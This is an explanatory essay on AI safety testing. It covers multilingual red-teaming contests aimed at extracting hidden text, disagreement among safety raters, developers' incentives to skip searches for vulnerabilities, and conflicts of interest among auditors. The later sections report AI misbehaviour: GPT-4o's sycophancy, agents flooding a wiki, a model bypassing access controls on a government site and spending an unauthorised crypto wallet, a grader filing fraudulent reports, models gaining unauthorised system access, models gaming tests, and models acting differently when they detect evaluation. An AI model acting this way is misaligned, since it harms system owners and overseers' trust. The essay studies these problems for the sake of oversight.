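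Larger contests have the same limitation. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red teaming competitions, held one with the UK AI Security Institute that drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a month. About 62,000 succeeded. Every attempt aimed at one of 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had chosen, so the contest revealed much more about how to cause those behaviours than about whether the list was complete.

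### Testing in other languages

Most testing is still in English, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has organised two of the largest attempts to change this.

For the first challenge, in late 2024, IMDA brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 people took part online. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the experts began by naming the prejudices that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste to the shared list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. The experts then tested four models, writing as ordinary users would, and recorded 1,335 biased answers in half a day. In 86% of these cases, a single message was enough to produce a biased answer.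 Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well, so a tester who searched only for insults could miss this kind of bias.

About 69% of the successful prompts were in a regional language and 31% in English. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but acknowledged that the testers' command of each language affected the result. The percentages are also shares of all successes rather than success rates. If testers made twice as many attempts in regional languages as in English, about two-thirds of their successes would be in regional languages even if the safeguards worked equally well in both.

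The second exercise, in January 2026, largely fixed this problem. More than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a regional language, trying to make them reveal a hidden piece of text. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages or dialects | 48% | 59% |
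| Exploiting how the system breaks up text | 22% | 53% |
| Exploiting politeness, authority or social customs | 38% | 26% |
| Reframing the task so that the safety rules seem not to apply | 46% | 47% |

The regional versions were much weaker against the second type of attack but stronger against the third, so a developer can't assume that English results are always the best case. Testing one other language wouldn't be enough either. Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness in their own version, but similar prompts in Vietnamese didn't work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

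The comparison is imperfect because some countries' applications ran on a different model from others', and people could reuse an idea that had worked in one language when they tried the other. It is still better evidence than the 2024 figures, because the same people attempted the same tasks in both languages.

Testers from a country can also be a narrow sample of its people. The University of Tokyo (2024) lists six participants from Japan in the first exercise, all from universities, research institutes or AI organisations. They would recognise prejudices that a Californian wouldn't, but might miss those that a Japanese factory worker faces.

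For some languages, even a small team is hard to assemble. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The paper recommends automated red teaming as a partial solution, but calls human review the best standard where cultural nuance matters. Automatic translation could help a developer check whether a known attack works in Yoruba, but it wouldn't reveal which insults or rumours circulate among Yoruba speakers.

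### Judging the same answer differently

To study judgement alone, researchers show many people the same material. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four ethnic groups. Each person rated every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, whereas most projects collect three to five. They used 173 raters from India and the US for a second set of 990 conversations.

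About a third of the ratings in the smaller set were "unsafe". Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts helped write the company's guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed more. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others, but they focused on how much members of each group agreed with one another.

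STAR measured how judgments differed between raters from the targeted group and outsiders. When the assignment was to provoke hate speech, raters from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, but they were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer.

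The chatbots in these studies are long out of date, but more recent work with other material has also found modest average differences. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 AI-generated images. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters. If a Black rater and a white rater each scored how harmful they personally found an image, the Black rater would give the higher score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 between women and men, and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters.

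Even when average differences between groups are small, the groups can disagree more strongly about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared their verdicts with those of five raters from outside it. Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the outside panel would probably have passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in this category. The proportion would be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

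Ethnicity may also be a poor guide to whom a developer should recruit. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to score the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Characteristics of the requests explained 27% of the variation in scores. The raters' own characteristics explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of them were included. People who had experienced abuse online gave higher scores, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect by itself, though it changed how much weight people gave to certain harms, such as harm to children. A developer looking for new perspectives might therefore do better to ask people about their experiences than to set ethnic quotas.

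### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some of this disagreement may not reflect anyone's perspective. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often rate things they have no settled opinion about. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) In one set of ratings, the same person gave an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

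Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for requests in Li and colleagues' data that had the same meaning but different wording. When one person had scored both versions, the two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict changed on 18.6% of the requests. They couldn't have screened these raters out beforehand, because age, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

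The wording result comes from only three pairs of requests, and a careful reader might see some difference in meaning between the two reactor requests. The raters removed for inconsistency scored requests about 13 points lower on average, which could mean they were careless about real dangers. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may also have removed people who were simply more tolerant.

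Inconsistency of this kind can't easily explain the gap in STAR's hate speech ratings, because random errors tend to cancel out over many conversations. It matters more for judgments about single items. Rastogi and colleagues had only about six ratings per image from each ethnic group, so one or two erratic raters could have put an image on a group's list. The researchers repeated their simulation 100 times, but drew from the same few people each time. A developer could find out how much this matters by asking raters to score some items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

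### Whose judgement should count

If raters are consistent but still disagree with each other, the developer needs a rule for turning their judgements into a decision, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

Suppose a developer blocks any answer with a harm score of at least 50 out of 100. Members of a small religion give a joke about their religion a score of 30, members of a stricter religion give it 80, and everyone else gives it 20. If each religion supplies a tenth of the raters, the average is 27 and the joke passes. It also passes if the developer uses only the score from the religion it mocks, but fails if the developer uses the score from the group most worried about it. If members of the mocked religion gave it 60 instead, the average would rise only to 30, so the joke would still pass even though the people it mocks consider it harmful.

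Averaging everyone's scores cancels out random errors and gives everyone a say, but a small group will nearly always be outvoted. Following the most worried group prevents that, but it lets any group veto an answer that others find useful. It also magnifies errors. Suppose 30 groups all believe an answer deserves a score of 40, but individual scores typically stray from this by 20 points (the standard deviation). With five raters per group, each group has about a 13% chance of averaging over 50 by accident, and the chance that at least one group does so is about 99%. With 100 raters per group, that chance is close to zero, but few developers could afford 3,000 raters for every answer.

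Weidinger and colleagues favour giving priority to the people an answer concerns, arguing that they know the subject best and have the most legitimate claim to judge it. This works reasonably well for insults but less well for instructions that could help someone attack a city, where almost anyone might be a victim. Members of a group also don't necessarily agree with each other. Rastogi and colleagues measured the ratio of people's agreement with their own group to their agreement with everyone else. It was highest for young Black raters, at about 1.4, but close to 1 for most groups, so people in those groups agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another.

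STAR dealt with such disagreements through arbitration. Two members of the targeted group rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third member read both explanations and gave a verdict. Most arbitrators weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side, and their explanations often showed that the raters had understood the rule differently, for example on whether a fictional story can promote hatred. A developer can fix that by rewriting the rule, but when the raters disagree about values, the arbitrator's opinion still decides the verdict.

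Where possible, Li and colleagues would avoid a single verdict on what counts as harmful. They found that safety models predicted people's harm ratings better when the researchers adapted the models to each person, which suggests that a chatbot could apply different limits for different users. That seems sensible for crude jokes, which mainly affect the person asking, but it makes no sense for weapons or harassment, where other people would get hurt.

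No rule suits every hazard, so a developer will probably need several. It would be wise to choose them before collecting the ratings, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick whichever rule allows the launch.

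## Why a developer may overlook a vulnerability

A developer that chooses how to combine ratings after seeing them may honestly believe it has picked the most sensible rule. The same can happen wherever staff have to use their judgement and one answer suits the company, such as when they decide how long to test, which tests to run, how to read an ambiguous result, whether to delay the release or what to publish. People who would never hide a known vulnerability can still stop looking a week early or decide that an odd result is probably noise.

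### When looking doesn't pay

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw. Looking for the flaw costs $2 million and will definitely reveal it if it exists. Fixing it costs $20 million, and leaving it in place would do $500 million of harm to the public. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The developer pays the full cost of looking and fixing, but bears only part of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Let p be the probability of the flaw, s the developer's share of the harm, H the total harm, F the cost of fixing and C the cost of looking. If the developer would fix whatever it found, its average gain from looking is:

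p(sH − F) − C

| Whose gain | Share of harm | Calculation ($ million) | Average gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | 0.1 × (500 − 20) − 2 | $46 million |
| A developer with high exposure | 20% | 0.1 × (100 − 20) − 2 | $6 million |
| A developer with low exposure | 5% | 0.1 × (25 − 20) − 2 | −$1.5 million |

The developer that bears 20% of the harm gains by looking for vulnerabilities, but the one that bears 5% saves $1.5 million by not looking, even though society would have gained $46 million if it had looked.

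A developer that bears 8% of the harm would break even by searching for the flaw. Between 4% and 8%, it wouldn't pay to search but would fix the flaw if somebody else pointed it out, because the developer's share of the harm would exceed the $20 million repair cost. An outsider who searched at their own expense could therefore get the flaw fixed just by reporting it. Below 4%, the developer wouldn't fix the flaw even if it were told.

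Finding a flaw can also increase what the developer owes. Suppose a flaw would cause $500 million in harm and could be repaired for $20 million. The developer would pay for 3% of the harm, or $15 million, if it never knew about the flaw, but a court would make it pay for 10%, or $50 million, if it had found the flaw and left it alone. Once it knew, repairing the flaw would be cheaper than leaving it, but would still cost $5 million more than never finding it. The developer would therefore do better not to look, even if looking were free. Anderljung and colleagues described this incentive to stay unaware.

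Optimism can lead a developer to skip a search, just as bearing only a small share of the harm can. If staff at the more exposed developer believed the chance of a flaw was 2% instead of 10%, they would expect to lose $0.4 million by looking and would skip the search in good faith. An outsider who saw only that decision couldn't tell whether ignorance or self-interest caused it, and the staff might not know either.

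Real developers don't know these figures and probably never do the calculation. The model still shows which way their decisions will tend to err and what would have to change to correct them.

### How long to test

A single search rarely settles whether a flaw exists. Suppose instead that each week of testing costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of revealing the flaw if it is there. Every week without a discovery makes it less likely that the flaw exists, so the next week is worth less. With the other numbers unchanged, testing would benefit society for up to four weeks, but a developer that bears 20% of the harm would stop after two. Before subtracting its $2 million cost, the third week would be worth about $6.5 million to society on average but only $1.1 million to the developer.

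Testing before release can also cost sales. If each week of delay cost this developer another $1 million, it would stop testing after one week. Some of the lost sales would go to competitors, so society as a whole would lose less than the developer.

Some evidence suggests that testing periods have become shorter. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, reports that some outside testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arose because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

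Axios's reporting agrees with what Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025, but both are mainly evidence about outside testing. Axios gives no figures for how testing periods changed from one model to the next, and testers have an interest in asking for more time. A week of testing may achieve more than it once did, since software can now run many tests automatically. But Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them, which makes the results of a quick test harder to trust.

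Testing for vulnerabilities also becomes more expensive as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test that required models to find serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. One leading developer dismissed this concern and suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws. That would have cost the developer less but shifted some of the risk to the owners of the systems the model searched.

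### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

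*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour high-scoring answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' tendency to favour agreeable answers probably made this worse.

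The company had four main kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | None specifically measured sycophancy |
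| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the launch process. It measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Adding a test to a research project poses little risk to a developer's schedule, but a test that can block a release may delay the launch. OpenAI doesn't say that this is why it had no launch-blocking test for sycophancy.

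OpenAI's staff then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They released it because the trial users had responded well, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they appeared. Many users enjoy flattery, so it may raise a model's score in a trial that measures whether people like the model. The trial also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the company had just added to the model's training. If those ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, it was likely to score well on them. Only the testers were in a position to notice that something was wrong, but they could report only an impression. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

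A developer that reads such a warning correctly may still not act on it. In the invented example, suppose that holding back the release and fixing the flaw costs $20 million whether or not the flaw is real. A developer that bears 20% of the $500 million harm would wait only if it thought the chance of the flaw was above 20%, but waiting would be better for society at any chance above 4%. An experienced tester's vague doubt could easily support an estimate between 4% and 20%.

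The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early responses over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The original decision was reasonable in some ways, because many vague doubts turn out to be wrong and a company that stopped for every one of them would never release anything. This update was also easy to reverse, but OpenAI could do so quickly only because the flattery was obvious within two days. A model that slowly made people dependent on it might have passed the same checks and stayed in use for months.

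The case is clear evidence that a developer can give favourable numbers more weight than a correct warning. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't mention commercial pressure. OpenAI had no test for the flaw, which left a gap in its knowledge. But it also trusted a measure of popularity over its testers, and a developer has an obvious financial reason to find popularity convincing.

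OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future launches, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the measurements looked good. It also planned to invite some users to try certain models early and comment on them. It had expected the update's changes to be subtle, so it hadn't announced them in advance, and it admitted that this was poor communication.

### What to publish

A developer can mislead people by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its developer tests it on ten different sets of 100 requests, all equally difficult. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will be about 94% on average. If the developer publishes only that one, the model will appear to fail about 6% of the time instead of 10%. But a developer may have a good reason to leave out a result, such as a faulty test or details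 that would help an attacker.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers publish selectively, because they don't see the unpublished scores. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can strongly influence when outside reviewers assess them, what the assessment covers and what becomes public. Developers therefore have the opportunity to publish only favorable results.

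eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that an economist left OpenAI and accused it of suppressing economic research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it was also "the leading actor" in AI and had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Because the dispute was about economics, it is weak evidence of whether the company withholds safety results.

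There is better evidence that OpenAI didn't disclose one incident. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't told the public about the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

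OpenAI said the industry had no standards for reporting such incidents, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes its statement that it was "past time for us to define standards". The lack of a standard is a problem because a developer can't publish every mistake its models make. It also lets the company with the most to lose decide what to report. OpenAI promised to write rules only after outsiders had published the story. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes its first six reports under the new rules, which followed within two weeks.

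### The three dismissed researchers

What outsiders learn also depends on what a developer's staff feel free to tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed publicly about what staff could share. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

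Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers after an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or give details of what each person had done.

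Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, adds that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

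Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking details of the design of OpenAI's models to *The Information*, a news site that had published an article on the subject in September.

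The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an outside investigator, particularly if the rules were changing. A developer also has good reasons to control such information, which may include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. However, OpenAI hasn't published the evidence needed to judge whether dismissal was fair, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed.

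Whoever is right, the dismissals could limit what outsiders learn, because employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, though this is the impression of three people who had just left the company. OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns covers protection from retaliation and reporting outside the company, but such a policy offers limited help when the dispute is about whether someone mishandled information.

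The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end METR's work or restrict outside access. METR kept its role and was among the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November, although critics thought the assessors had less access than the company had promised.

### Pressure to look

A developer has more reason to look for vulnerabilities when it bears more of the harm its models cause. It may lose users or have to pay court-awarded damages, and a damaged reputation may make it harder to sell its next model or hire people to build it. The GPT-4o reversal shows how quickly a company can act when its users notice a problem.

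Customers can't respond to flaws they don't know about, and people may never connect a slow or indirect harm with the model that caused it. Lawsuits can also fail to make a developer pay for all the harm it causes. If a flaw costs each of ten million people $50, the total harm is $500 million, but few would find it worthwhile to sue alone. A court also can't collect more than a company has. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Both measures would give someone with money at stake a reason to ask about hazards before any harm occurred.

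Staff can apply pressure too. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Anthropic senior safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page resignation letter. A developer that depends on scarce researchers has reason to avoid such departures. But when staff resign, the company also loses some of the people most likely to look for hazards.

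Developers sometimes publish damaging information about themselves. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after the Hugging Face attack. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task.

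These disclosures are good evidence that the pressure works to some extent, since OpenAI could have kept quiet about most of these cases. But they came late. The four cases that OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, and the company didn't know about three of them until August or September. Most of the 19 had occurred in May or June. The delay in discovering them suggests that OpenAI hadn't been looking hard enough. Any further delay before publication was partly a choice, though some of that time may have gone into investigating the cases and contacting the owners of the affected systems. The company can report faster, as it did with an incident on 6 October that was on the page within ten days.

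OpenAI said it had since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all of its evaluations. That implies it had previously left some of this activity unmonitored. Low-cost automated checks had also been unreliable. In the hospital case, the AI model grading the work marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the 6 October incident, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

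Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified all of these agencies. The company judged the effects to be minimal but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on Anthropic's judgement of how serious the incidents were, although the agencies can contradict it.

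Disclosures like these can disadvantage the companies that make them. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than a rival that does neither. Differences in the number of published incidents may therefore reflect how hard each company looked more than how safe its models are.

The wish to publish quickly can also make a search less thorough. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some relevant transcripts. The company noticed them in August while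 gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might have overlooked it for longer if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

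## When a reviewer's incentives differ from the developer's

An outsider can make a developer search more thoroughly, as Anthropic's discovery of its fourth incident suggests. But an outsider who depends on the developer has reasons to avoid bad news. Asking who selects the reviewer, who pays, who can end the work, and who gains from a harsh or mild finding helps show how strong those reasons are.

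AI developers usually choose their own reviewers. OpenAI chose the four groups it signed agreements with on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. A company that chooses good reviewers this year can therefore choose different ones next year, and it can usually end the work too. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

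Payment can influence a reviewer even when the fee is fixed. Suppose an evaluation company makes $300,000 in profit on each assessment and expects to do four more for the same developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, it costs the company $300,000 on average, which is its whole profit on the current job. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar evaluators from accepting any payment or reward that depends on their findings. That might cover repeat business in principle, but it would be hard to prove that a developer didn't renew a contract because of a finding. An unpaid reviewer faces the same problem if the developer controls its access.

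Some reviewers may benefit from harsh findings, such as a charity that raises money by warning about AI, a competitor of the developer, or an academic who needs a striking paper. Their harsh findings need checking, as do mild findings from a contractor hired by the developer, because in both cases the reviewer may gain from the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

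Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

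The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233 had a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
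- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, while the checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because it then shows compliance without looking too good to be true.

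Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since the assigned auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Their auditors reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

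The plants also polluted less under the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new arrangement, mostly because its waste water was cleaner. This estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

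The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when the accuracy payments began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise check became more accurate at plants that had hired them. The researchers expected that higher pay alone would have had little effect, because without checks an auditor could keep the extra money. They estimated the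 cost of the package at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years if the checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Bond ratings and car emissions

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

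S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a higher rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974. This pattern is strong evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, but the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they pay, and there is some evidence that ratings became better at predicting defaults after issuers began paying.

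*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that an investor's own position can bias the credit ratings it pays for, although the bias is smaller when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. Having investors pay instead of the rated company may therefore replace one bias with another.

Vehicle testing shows what can happen when customers choose among many reviewers. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions, and a garage that passes a car may win years of repair work from its owner. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient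 when they faced competition. The researchers couldn't assign competitors at random, but competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which differences between the cars are unlikely to explain.

Twenty groups that all test an AI model should find more hazards than two would. But if the twenty compete to be the one the developer hires, each has a stronger reason to please the developer.

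### What carries over to AI

AI developers typically choose their reviewers and control their access, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues believed that this conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Their experiment is good evidence that changing the arrangement can change what the same reviewers report. But the size of the effect in Gujarat is no guide to its size in AI, because nobody knows how often AI evaluators soften their findings now.

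The repeat checks will be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, everyone measured the same pollutants with standard instruments and compared them with a legal limit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that others could verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If two teams using different methods disagree about such a risk, the disagreement doesn't show that either team was dishonest.

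Paying reviewers to agree with a second team could be harmful. If AI reviewers' findings overlapped as little as the usability professionals' did, the reward would penalise anyone who found a hazard that the second team had missed. Repeat checks make more sense for specific vulnerabilities, since a checker can try the same prompt again. In a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, whoever commissions an audit secretly changes something to see whether the auditor reports it. A developer or regulator could likewise plant a known flaw in a test copy of a model and check which reviewers mention it.

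Surprise inspections may also work less well, because a model can change its answers depending on who seems to be using it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt of the evaluation group Transluce describes an experiment that changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The model tended to answer more cautiously when the user supposedly worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that evaluators should sometimes appear to be ordinary users.

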